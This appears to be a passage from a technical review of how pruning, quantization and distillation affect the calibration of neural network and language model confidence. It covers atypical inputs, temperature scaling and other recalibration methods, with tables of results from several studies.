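| Teacher | Task | ECE of teacher | ECE of ordinary student | ECE of Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several prompts | Amazon | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
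| Several prompts | SST2 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Several prompts | YouTube | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| Several prompts | Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| Sampled weights | Amazon | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Sampled weights | SST2 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Sampled weights | YouTube | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Sampled weights | Yahoo | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Most students were about as well calibrated as their teachers or better. The main exception was the Dirichlet student on YouTube comments, whose ECE was three times its teacher's. The ordinary student had the lower ECE in four of the eight comparisons, so the Dirichlet outputs are not reliably better for calibration, but they add a separate measure of disagreement. The Dirichlet student also ran 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher with several prompts.

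Nemani and colleagues point out that a perfect copy could not have been better calibrated than its teacher. They suggest early stopping as one explanation for their students' better calibration. They used the true labels to choose the version with the lowest NLL, which favours well-calibrated students. The Dirichlet loss also depends on the average logarithm of the teacher's probabilities, so the student's probability need not equal the teacher's average even after perfect training. These students shared their teacher's architecture, and students of the weight-sampling teacher could start from its fine-tuned weights. This is a much easier case than distilling into a small model.

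### Agents and the calibration-transfer gap

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Its developer may want to estimate, at any step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. The estimator may use token probabilities, stated confidence or other signals. Lin and colleagues ask what happens when a developer fits such an estimator to a large agent and then applies it to a smaller agent distilled from the large one.

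Suppose the student carries out many tasks, and the teacher's estimator gives a chance of success partway through each one. Let $s(c)$ be the share of tasks that the student completes among those with an estimate of $c$. The calibration-transfer gap that Lin and colleagues define is then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{c} \, | s(c) - c |$$

This is the largest difference between the estimate and how often the student succeeds, over all values of the estimate. They assume it is zero for the teacher.

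Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the gap could grow. First, a less capable student may fail where the teacher would have recovered. If the teacher completes 80% of tasks after a failed web search and the student completes only 50%, an estimate of 0.8 is right for the teacher but 0.3 too high for the student. Second, small imitation errors can lead the student into situations that the teacher rarely met. If the student has an independent 5% chance of departing from the teacher's behaviour at each step, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps.

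On-policy distillation might reduce the gap, because the student trains on situations that it reaches itself, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. None of their 120 core papers measured whether confidence in whole-task success was calibrated when a distilled student carried out the tasks. A test would also need to fit an estimator directly to the student, because the gap measures only how well the teacher's estimator carries over, not whether the student's own confidence is calibrated.

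## Is confidence after compression less reliable on unusual inputs?

Uncompressed models are usually more overconfident on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Pruning reduces image classifiers' accuracy more on distorted photographs than on clean ones, so their overconfidence on distorted photographs would grow unless their confidence fell by as much. One study found that 4-bit copies of language models distinguished right answers from wrong ones on misspelled questions at least as well as the originals did, but it did not measure calibration separately from accuracy.

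### How an average hides a group

Suppose a model makes 900 predictions on typical inputs and 100 on unusual ones.

| Inputs | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Unusual | 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.883 | +0.007 |

The overall gap is close to zero because slight underconfidence on the many typical inputs nearly cancels severe overconfidence on the few unusual ones. If the two groups fell into separate bins, the ECE would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.043, far below the gap of 0.25 on the unusual inputs. If the unusual inputs also had a confidence of 0.90, both groups would share a bin and the ECE would be 0.017.

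Compression could harm performance on unusual inputs without changing the average much. If it lowered accuracy on those inputs from 0.55 to 0.45 and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point and the overall gap would rise to 0.017, which is hard to tell from measurement error. But the model would be overconfident by 0.35 on the unusual inputs, which matters to a clinic whose scanner produces mostly images of that kind.

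### What makes an input atypical

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call an input atypical if the training data contain few inputs like it. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_{y} \log P(x \mid y)$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of $x$ among inputs of class $y$. An input has high atypicality only if it is unlikely for every class. Rare examples within the training data count too, so the term covers more than inputs from a different source.

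To estimate atypicality, the researchers fit a Gaussian to each class's activations in a network's second-to-last layer, with the same spread for all classes. Atypicality is half the squared distance to the nearest class centre, measured relative to that spread, plus a constant. For a language model, they use the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole prompt. This score also grows with the prompt's length, so a long but ordinary prompt can score as more atypical than a short, strange one.

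Atypicality and confidence are different. For example, in a network with a single activation and two equally common classes, centred at 0 and 4 and each with a standard deviation of 1, the correct margin between the classes at activation $x$ is $4x - 8$.

| Activation | Atypicality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 18.9 | Almost exactly 1 |

At an activation of 2, the model's confidence is low because the input lies midway between the classes. At 10, its confidence is close to 100%, although the input is six standard deviations from the nearest class centre and the training data would contain almost nothing like it. The margin keeps rising linearly beyond the training data, whether or not the pattern still holds there.

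### Overconfidence on atypical inputs before compression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted test inputs into five equal groups by atypicality and computed the ECE of each group. The table shows three of the five groups. MNLI is a set of sentence pairs that a model labels by whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Model and data | Most typical fifth | Middle fifth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
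| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.084 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.065 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.101 | 0.371 |

On CIFAR-10, the most atypical fifth of images had nearly all of the calibration error. With the same bins, the ECE over all images can't exceed the average of the five groups, 0.033, so it is at most a quarter of the ECE on the most atypical fifth.

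ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers also compared predictions made with similar confidence. Among these, predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. This is stronger evidence than the ECE table because it shows that atypicality gives information about errors that confidence alone doesn't.

They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, whose margin is a weighted sum of the input's features. The proof assumes that the features follow a bell curve and are only weakly related to the classes, and that the training sample is large but finite. Under these assumptions, the model is overconfident on average, and more so on atypical inputs.

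An error in a weight, including a rounding error from quantization, shifts the margin in proportion to the feature the weight multiplies, so it matters most for inputs with large features. But the theorem concerns errors that come from fitting weights to limited data, and rounding can raise or lower a weight, so the theorem does not show that quantization adds overconfidence on atypical inputs.

### Recalibration that accounts for atypicality

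Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each group, and the temperatures were higher for more atypical groups. A single temperature is a compromise between them and can make calibration worse for some groups, as it did with ResNet18 on ImageNet.

| Images, by atypicality | ECE, no recalibration | ECE, one temperature | ECE, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical fifth | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
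| Second fifth | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Third fifth | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Most atypical fifth | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

The last column shows their own method, which replaces each log-probability as follows, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a(x)) \, \log p(y \mid x) + s_y$$

The factor $\phi$ is a quadratic function of atypicality and works like an inverse temperature, so the correction varies from input to input. The score $s_y$ makes class $y$ more or less likely. The method has only three more parameters than there are classes, and the researchers fitted them on held-out labelled data. The class scores can change the model's answers, and therefore its accuracy.

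The atypicality-aware method helps most where a single temperature works poorly. For WideResNet28 on CIFAR-100, a single temperature cut ECE on the most atypical fifth of inputs from 0.371 to 0.105, and the atypicality-aware method did no better (0.109) despite its extra parameters.

The atypicality-aware method helped more on rare classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it on a ResNeXt50 network trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few examples. On the rarest fifth of classes, the network had an accuracy of 11.3% and an ECE of 0.324. Scaling with a single temperature lowered that ECE to 0.230, while the atypicality-aware method lowered it to 0.082 and raised accuracy to 31.8%. On the most common fifth, however, the atypicality-aware method reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 62.7%.

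They also recalibrated a classifier of skin conditions and measured its ECE for each group of skin tones. With the atypicality-aware method, the worst group had an ECE of 0.072, close to the best group's 0.062 under temperature scaling. The method did not use skin-tone labels, yet it did better than fitting a separate temperature for each skin tone, possibly because the smallest group had only 131 images for fitting.

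Prediction sets, which list enough answers to include the right one at a chosen rate, can have the same problem even when they meet that rate on average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built sets for ResNet50 on ImageNet with a 95% target. The sets met the target overall but fell short on atypical and low-confidence images. Setting separate thresholds for groups of images with similar confidence and atypicality improved coverage where it had fallen short.

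All of these models were uncompressed. The method should also work on a compressed model, but compression changes the activations used to estimate atypicality, so a developer would have to redo that estimate and refit the correction.

### Where pruned and dense image classifiers disagree

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, measured accuracy and agreement, not confidence. They chose agreement because neural networks' probabilities are often miscalibrated. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their most common answer for each test image with that of 30 dense networks.

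| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly, of 1,000 | Images with a different most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

The dense networks were 76.7% accurate. A class counts as unevenly affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The significance test should flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 classes flagged at 16 bits are probably noise. The 2,019 disputed images at 16 bits probably also reflect chance differences between networks, since rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network. Rounding to 8 bits added few disputed images to that number, while removing 90% of the weights more than doubled it.

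The dense networks also did worse on the disputed images. They were right on 40% of the images disputed at 90% sparsity, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which were disputed. The disputed images were more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20%, compared with 9% of the others), to show several objects (59% and 40%), and to belong to classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two kinds of crab (44% and 9%). Many disputed images are therefore ambiguous, but not necessarily atypical, because an image can be typical of two classes at once.

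Distorted photographs are a clearer case of unusual input. The table shows accuracy before and after removing 90% of the weights.

| Test images | Dense | 90% removed | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 |
| Brightened | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 |
| Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel) | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.6 |
| Impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 |

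On images with impulse noise, the pruned networks' mean confidence would have had to fall by about 17 points for calibration to stay the same. If confidence had fallen by only 4 points, as accuracy did on unchanged images, overconfidence would have grown by about 13 points. Hooker and colleagues did not measure confidence, so either outcome is possible.

A direct test would use the original model to group inputs by atypicality, so that the groups stay the same, and compare the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each group before and after compression. Each group would need enough inputs to detect a change. Suppose compression turns 7% of a group's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 points. The standard error of that loss is about 3 points with 100 inputs and 1 point with 1,000, so only the larger group would give a clear result.

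### Misspelled and altered questions

In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested four LLaMA models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They quantized the models to between 2 and 8 bits, mainly with six methods that include GPTQ and AWQ, and asked them 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The main results on unusual inputs come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

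The researchers altered the questions in 15 ways to imitate how people type. Nine of these change characters, for example by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or adding an emoji. The other six change words, for example by inserting slang or translating single words into another language. The researchers applied each alteration at two strengths, 4 and 16 changes per question.

The researchers say the alterations preserve meaning, but 16 changes are a lot for a short question. "What is the capital of France?" has 30 characters and six words, so the strong version would change about half the characters or every word.

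Uncertainty here is the entropy averaged over the answer's tokens, and AUROC measures how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The table shows results for the original 16-bit models on TriviaQA, averaged over all 15 alterations.

| Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 4 changes | Accuracy, 16 changes | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, 4 changes | AUROC, 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
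| 1 billion | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.078 | 0.683 | 0.636 | 0.578 |
| 3 billion | 0.549 | 0.384 | 0.189 | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.608 |
| 8 billion | 0.691 | 0.519 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| 70 billion | 0.728 | 0.706 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.557 | 0.595 |

The alterations made the three smaller models less accurate and lowered AUROC, which measures how well entropy detects errors. The 70-billion-parameter model kept more of its accuracy, but its entropy was no better than chance at detecting errors on unaltered questions and improved as the alterations became more severe.

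### The peak at 4 bits

Ayadi and colleagues compared models by their total number of bits, which is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Qwen3-8B at 16 bits and Qwen3-32B at 4 bits both take about 15.3 gigabytes, so a developer with that much memory can choose between them. For each bit width, the researchers fitted a curve to a measure $\mathcal{L}$, such as AUROC, as a function of total bits $B$:

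$$\mathcal{L}(B) = a(\log B)^2 + b \log B + c$$

Accuracy rose steadily with total bits, and 4-bit models were the most accurate for a given amount of memory. Reliability, measured by AUROC and the Brier score, rose and then fell, peaking in 4-bit models of moderate size. The patterns were similar in two other model families, OPT and Qwen3, although some larger Qwen3 models also did well at 3 bits.

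They attribute the advantage of 4 bits to two effects. A 4-bit model can have twice as many parameters as an 8-bit model of the same total size. It also stays close to its original, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. At 2 bits, the outputs differ so much from the original's that the extra parameters don't make up for it.

Knowing which model is most reliable for a given amount of memory helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't show that quantizing a particular model makes it more reliable. The closest test of that compared the 8-billion-parameter model with five 4-bit versions on all 15 alterations. Accuracy stayed close to the original's, and AUROC was higher with the GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ methods. Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization improves robustness to such alterations, but their impact statement lists decreased robustness as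 a possible risk.

### Does quantization make language models more reliable?

The claim that compression makes confidence less reliable on unusual inputs is based on measures that don't isolate calibration. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and its values for altered and unaltered questions are calculated from different sets of mistakes.

Ayadi and colleagues measured calibration with a Brier score for each token, summed over the vocabulary, which also rewards accuracy. Suppose only two tokens are ever plausible. A model that gives its chosen token a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its average score is 0.48. A model that gives its chosen token 0.99 and is right 90% of the time is overconfident by 0.09, but its average score is much better, at 0.20. A larger 4-bit model can therefore get a better Brier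 score by being more accurate, even if it is worse calibrated.

The fall in reliability at large sizes depends heavily on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose AUROC of 0.503 is strange for an accurate model. This result may come from averaging entropy over up to 20 generated tokens. If the answer takes one token and the model keeps writing, the later tokens mostly determine the average. For example, an answer token with an entropy of 0.2 and one with an entropy of 2.0, each followed by 19 tokens that average 1.0, give means of 0.96 and 1.05. This would not explain why the smaller models did better, and Ayadi and colleagues did not identify the cause.

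The curves are also slightly biased towards quantized models because the researchers plotted only the best-performing method at each bit width. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they could choose among seven 4-bit versions but had only one 16-bit original. An AUROC of 0.7 measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.017, so the best of several versions can beat the original by chance. Each curve also fits three coefficients to at most four model sizes, so the exact position of its peak is uncertain.

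A separate comparison addresses part of this objection. When the researchers plotted five 4-bit methods separately, the methods often matched or beat the 16-bit originals on uncertainty and Brier score. But in a check on 100 questions, 3-bit models had the best Brier scores for their size at two of the three sampling temperatures, including the one used in the main experiments.

Two of the four authors list an affiliation with Pruna AI, a company that compresses models, so they have a commercial interest in favourable results. The measurements may still be correct, but this is a reason to want an independent repetition that reports accuracy and mean confidence separately. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that 4-bit quantization often leaves entropy about as useful for ranking answers as before, including on misspelled questions.

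### Pruning and quantization at equal memory

Ayadi and colleagues also pruned the LLaMA models with the one-step methods Wanda and SparseGPT. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights, or two out of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that lets suitable hardware run the models faster. Accuracy and reliability both fell as they removed more weights. Light pruning kept the models close to their originals but brought none of the gains of 4-bit quantization. Removing half the weights hurt reliability noticeably, though less in larger models.

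Removing half of a model's weights saves less memory than 4-bit quantization. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. With half its weights removed and the rest stored at 16 bits, it takes 9 gigabytes, 8 for the remaining values and 1 for recording which weights are zero, at one bit per weight. Pruning alone would have to remove about 81% of the weights to reach 4 gigabytes.

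At equal memory, a pruned model competes with a quantized model that started out larger. A 3-billion-parameter model with half its weights pruned takes about 3.4 gigabytes, close to the 4 gigabytes of the 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits. The quantized model would probably do better even if both methods did equal damage, because its original was more accurate. Ayadi and colleagues don't explain how they counted a pruned model's bits, so where the pruned models appear in the plot may also depend on whether they counted the memory needed to store the zeros and their positions.

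### Can disagreement between two copies reveal errors?

If confidence is unreliable on unusual inputs, a second signal could help flag mistakes. Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested a signal that needs no training. An 8-bit copy of a model answers a question, and the error score is one minus the probability that a copy with fewer bits gives to that answer when it reads the same question.

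The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with plain rounding on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions were used to choose the best second copy, which was the 6-bit one for both models. The other half were used to measure how well each score detected wrong answers.

| Score | Extra computation | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | None | 0.682 | 0.767 |
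| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 of an 8-bit pass | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Same 8-bit copy with the options in another order | One 8-bit pass | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement detected errors no better than the 8-bit copy's entropy, which is available without extra model runs. Disagreement and entropy had a rank correlation of 0.83 in the smaller model, as one would expect if quantization mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. Adding disagreement to the confidence measures raised the AUROC by 0.009 in the smaller model and by 0.003 in the larger one, where the gain was within the margin of error.

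Two of their examples show why disagreement between the copies is a weak signal of error. On a philosophy question about justice, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.894 and the 6-bit copy gave it only 0.361, so the disagreement correctly flagged an error. On an easy science question about water vapour, the 8-bit copy gave the right answer 0.816 and the 6-bit copy gave it 0.309. This produced an even higher error score, although the 8-bit copy was right.

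A more heavily compressed second copy made the signal worse. The 3-bit copy of the smaller model was about as accurate as guessing, and an alternative score that compares the two copies' full option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.41. The AUROC was below 0.5 because a nearly random copy disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right. Random weight noise with the same average error as 4-bit rounding worked about as well as the rounding, so the signal isn't specific to quantization.

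Reordering the options was better than entropy or disagreement between precisions at detecting confident mistakes, which are the hardest to catch. Among the third of questions on which the smaller model was most confident, 29.5% of its answers were wrong. On these questions, the AUROC was 0.755 for reordering, 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for disagreement between precisions. But when a larger model was also available, sending it the questions with the highest entropy gave better results for the same total computation than running an extra pass to measure disagreement or reorder the options.

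Khan and Allan Kevin T also tested whether the combined score carries over to other subjects. They fitted it on one of six groups of questions, such as humanities or science, and applied it to another. Over the 30 pairs, adding disagreement hardly changed the average AUROC, which rose from 0.643 to 0.648, or the ECE, which rose by 0.003. All the groups were multiple-choice questions in the same format, so the change in subject was much milder than misspelled questions or distorted images.

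## Does recalibration after compression restore reliable confidence?

Recalibration usually brings a compressed model's average confidence close to its accuracy on data similar to the data used for recalibration. It doesn't restore the answers that compression changed, or any lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Split conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, but a more damaged model needs larger sets to meet the guarantee.

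### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest recalibration method. Guo and colleagues describe it as a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, which passes a classifier's logit $z$ through $\sigma(az + b)$ with fitted $a$ and $b$. They found it was often the most effective of the methods they compared. A developer applies it to a compressed model in four steps:

1. Compress the model and freeze its weights.
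2. Run it on labelled inputs that neither training nor compression used, and save the logits.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest average NLL on those labels.
4. From then on, divide every logit by $T$ before applying softmax.

With $n$ held-out inputs, where $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ on input $i$ and $y_i$ is the true label, step 3 solves

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

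The search can't get stuck in a local minimum and doesn't need to run the model again. NLL is a suitable target because, on average, it is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities.

The held-out labels can't come from the training set. An image classifier often gets nearly all its training images right, so a temperature fitted to those images would make it more confident, not less.

### Why the old temperature may not fit

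Suppose a two-class model gives every held-out input a margin of 2, which is a confidence of 0.88, but is right on 75% of them. The NLL is lowest when the confidence is 0.75, which requires a margin of 1.10, so $T$ = 2/1.10 = 1.82. The table shows what happens if the developer then compresses the model and keeps this temperature.

| Effect of compression | New margin | New accuracy | Confidence with the old temperature | Best new temperature |
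|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| Margins shrink by a quarter | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.695 | 1.37 |
| Accuracy falls | 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.36 |

The temperature fitted before compression is too high if the margins shrink, which makes the model underconfident, and too low if accuracy falls, which makes it overconfident.

Refitting the temperature on a limited number of labels introduces sampling error. A measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 4.3 points with 100. Rounding Qwen3 models to FP8 barely changed the ECE of their token probabilities, so a temperature refitted on 100 labels could easily be less accurate than the old one. Refitting matters more at 4 bits and below, and after heavy pruning, where confidence or accuracy often moves by several points.

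### What one temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling never changes a model's answers, so it can't restore a correct answer that compression has changed. Yang and colleagues state this as a formal result. If quantization has changed a model's answer from "wolf" to "husky" on a photograph of a wolf, scaling can lower the model's confidence in "husky", but it lowers confidence just as much in correct answers with the same logits.

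A single temperature also can't correct errors that differ between inputs. In the example from Yang and colleagues, quantization moves an answer's confidence from 0.51 to 0.95. Restoring the original margin takes a temperature of 2.944/0.040, or about 74. For another answer that quantization had left at 0.99, that temperature would reduce the margin from 4.595 to 0.062 and the confidence to 0.52. A temperature fitted to many inputs is a compromise, so it would leave the first answer far too confident.

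A single temperature can still remove most of the average calibration error. Suppose a badly damaged two-class model gives half its answers a logit margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 5, but is right on 60% of both. Its confidences are 0.73 and 0.99, and its ECE is 0.26. The best temperature, about 10.6, changes the confidences to 0.52 and 0.62 and lowers the ECE to 0.05. The model is still more confident in the second half, although both halves are equally accurate. The atypicality-aware method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjusts the correction according to how unusual an input is, but it can correct only errors that vary with that measure.

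### Quantized image classifiers

Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, tested temperature scaling on ShuffleNetv2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne, three networks designed for phones and similar devices. They trained each network on CIFAR-100 and on PathMNIST, a set of about 107,000 small images of colorectal cancer tissue in nine classes.

They quantized the trained networks in three settings: 8-bit weights and activations, 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and 4 bits for both. They repeated each setting three times with a different fitting sample of 1,024 training images, using a modified version of the quantization code from Xia and colleagues. They compared ECE before and after temperature scaling but plotted the values without listing them, so the results show the direction of each change rather than its size.

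Accuracy and calibration worsened together as precision fell. They degraded least in GhostNet-VGG and more in ShuffleNetv2 and MobileOne, which use a kind of lightweight convolution known to accumulate rounding errors. With 4-bit activations, every network had very low accuracy and very high expected calibration error (ECE).

Temperature scaling worked well for most of the CIFAR-100 networks, including most quantized versions of ShuffleNetv2 and GhostNet-VGG. It did not fix the calibration of MobileOne with 4-bit weights, and large gaps between confidence and accuracy remained in all the networks with 4-bit activations. On PathMNIST, the higher-precision networks were already accurate and well calibrated, so scaling had little to improve. The most damaged networks stayed badly calibrated after scaling.

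The remaining gaps are larger than theory suggests. Raising the temperature can lower confidence almost to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.01 on CIFAR-100, so one temperature should be able to remove most of a damaged network's average overconfidence, as in the example with margins of 1 and 5. Kuang and Wong don't report the fitted temperatures or how they searched for them. The search may have stopped too early, or the errors may have varied between inputs much more than in the example.

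Of the three architectures, MobileOne was the best calibrated on CIFAR-100 before quantization and among the worst afterward. Kuang and Wong connect this to Xia and colleagues' finding that well-calibrated networks lose more accuracy when quantized. MobileOne's convolutions are a simpler explanation, but three architectures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### 4-bit language models

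Yang and colleagues quantized eight language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested them on nine question sets. With the NF4 format, ECE was worse than the original model's in 67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set. With GPTQ fitted on Wikipedia text, it was worse in 58%.

They then fitted one temperature to each combination. They did not rescale the original models. The table shows the average ECE and NLL of the quantized models minus those of the originals, so negative values mean the quantized model did better. The first three question sets contain difficult science questions, questions people often answer wrongly, and questions about whether a passage contains the answer to a given question.

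| Question sets | Quantization | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, SQuAD2 | GPTQ | −0.009 | −0.091 | −0.050 | −0.308 |
| ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, SQuAD2 | NF4 | +0.012 | −0.091 | +0.099 | −0.313 |
| Six other sets | GPTQ | +0.015 | −0.048 | +0.091 | −0.037 |
| Six other sets | NF4 | +0.015 | −0.050 | +0.078 | −0.076 |

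Scaling improved ECE and NLL in every row and left accuracy and flips unchanged. With NF4 on the six other sets, quantization raised the average ECE by 0.015 and scaling then lowered it by 0.065, so most of the error that scaling removed must already have been in the original models. Scaling the originals too would probably have removed the quantized models' apparent advantage.

The gains may also be slightly too large, because Yang and colleagues don't describe holding out questions for these fits. A single parameter fitted on 299 to 1,000 questions can't overfit much, so this matters less than leaving the original models unscaled.

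A temperature is valid only for the method of computing confidence that it was fitted to. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of quantized biomedical language models, found that changing how the scores were normalized reversed which of two models looked better calibrated, while accuracy hardly changed. This evidence is tentative because the study did not recalibrate the models and reports an error in its preliminary scoring. Arithmetic also supports the general point. If all the answer options are 20 tokens long, averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them divides every score by 20, which is the same as applying a temperature of 20. A fitted temperature would cancel that difference exactly. If the options differ in length, averaging can also change their order, and no single temperature can make the two rules agree.

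### More flexible calibrators

Calibrators with more parameters can change the answers. Yang and colleagues compared several on the six question sets:

- Option bias adds a fitted constant to each option's score.
- Vector scaling gives each option its own factor and its own constant.
- Matrix scaling replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant, and Dirichlet calibration does the same with log-probabilities.
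- Isotonic regression replaces probabilities using a step function that never decreases. It can change the answer when each option has its own function.

The results below are averages over 1,056 combinations of model, question set and quantization recipe. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model's probabilities.

| Calibrator | Accuracy | Agreement with the original's answers | Divergence from the original |
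|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6833 | 0.8245 | 0.0320 |
| Adaptive temperature | 0.6833 | 0.8245 | 0.0445 |
| Option bias | 0.6985 | 0.8147 | 0.0328 |
| Vector scaling | 0.7029 | 0.7773 | 0.0519 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.6992 | 0.7723 | 0.0550 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.6989 | 0.7740 | 0.0548 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.6991 | 0.7710 | 0.0561 |

The flexible calibrators raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, recovering up to half of the accuracy lost to quantization (the original models were 72.3% accurate on these sets). But the calibrated models gave the same answers as the originals less often than before calibration, so the calibrators were correcting the models towards the labels rather than undoing the effects of quantization.

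Yang and colleagues use a small example to show why improving a quantized model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) can conflict with keeping it close to the original model. The original model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the quantized model gives 0.45 and 0.55, and the second option is right, so quantization happened to correct a mistake. A calibrator that moves the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.90 improves the NLL but takes the model further from the original. One that restored the original's answer would bring back the mistake.

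On the other three question sets, vector scaling raised accuracy from 62.0% to 79.9%. The original models reached only 64.8%, so repairing quantization damage can't explain the whole gain. The calibrators may have learned patterns in how the questions and options were arranged, or Yang and colleagues may have tested them on the same questions used to fit them. Either way, the gains might not carry over to new questions.

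This comparison also doesn't report ECE, so it shows that flexible calibrators change more answers but not whether they calibrate better. Developers who need the compressed model to stay close to the original have a reason to avoid them. For others, the choice depends on whether the gains hold on labelled data not used for fitting.

### Recalibration with a soft prompt

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, recalibrated 4-bit models by training extra input instead of adjusting the output. They placed 256 learned vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the embedded question. These vectors have the same format as word embeddings but don't have to match any real word. They froze the quantized weights and trained the vectors to lower the NLL of the target text. They took at most 4,000 training examples each from ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Each example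 combined a question, the right answer, a model's answer and a label for whether the model's answer was correct.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same two sources and measured confidence in two ways. In the first, the model was asked whether an answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". In the second, the model was shown alternative answers and asked to state its confidence. Each model rated a shared pool of answers from all the models, so the results also cover confidence in other models' answers.

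One of their two measures, upper bound calibration error (UBCE), can be lower (better) for an overconfident model than for a perfectly calibrated one. UBCE is the average distance between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated and has a UBCE of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If its confidence is always 1.0, it is overconfident by 0.3, but its UBCE is 0.30. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at 0.21 and 0.30, so it is the better guide here, although it doesn't measure calibration alone.

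The table gives the range of changes in the Brier score after soft-prompt training, over two question sets and two quantization methods. Negative values are improvements.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.3% to +16.4% | −31.5% to +16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | −43.0% to −35.1% | −44.0% to −26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −14.6% to +5.4% | −53.4% to −40.4% |

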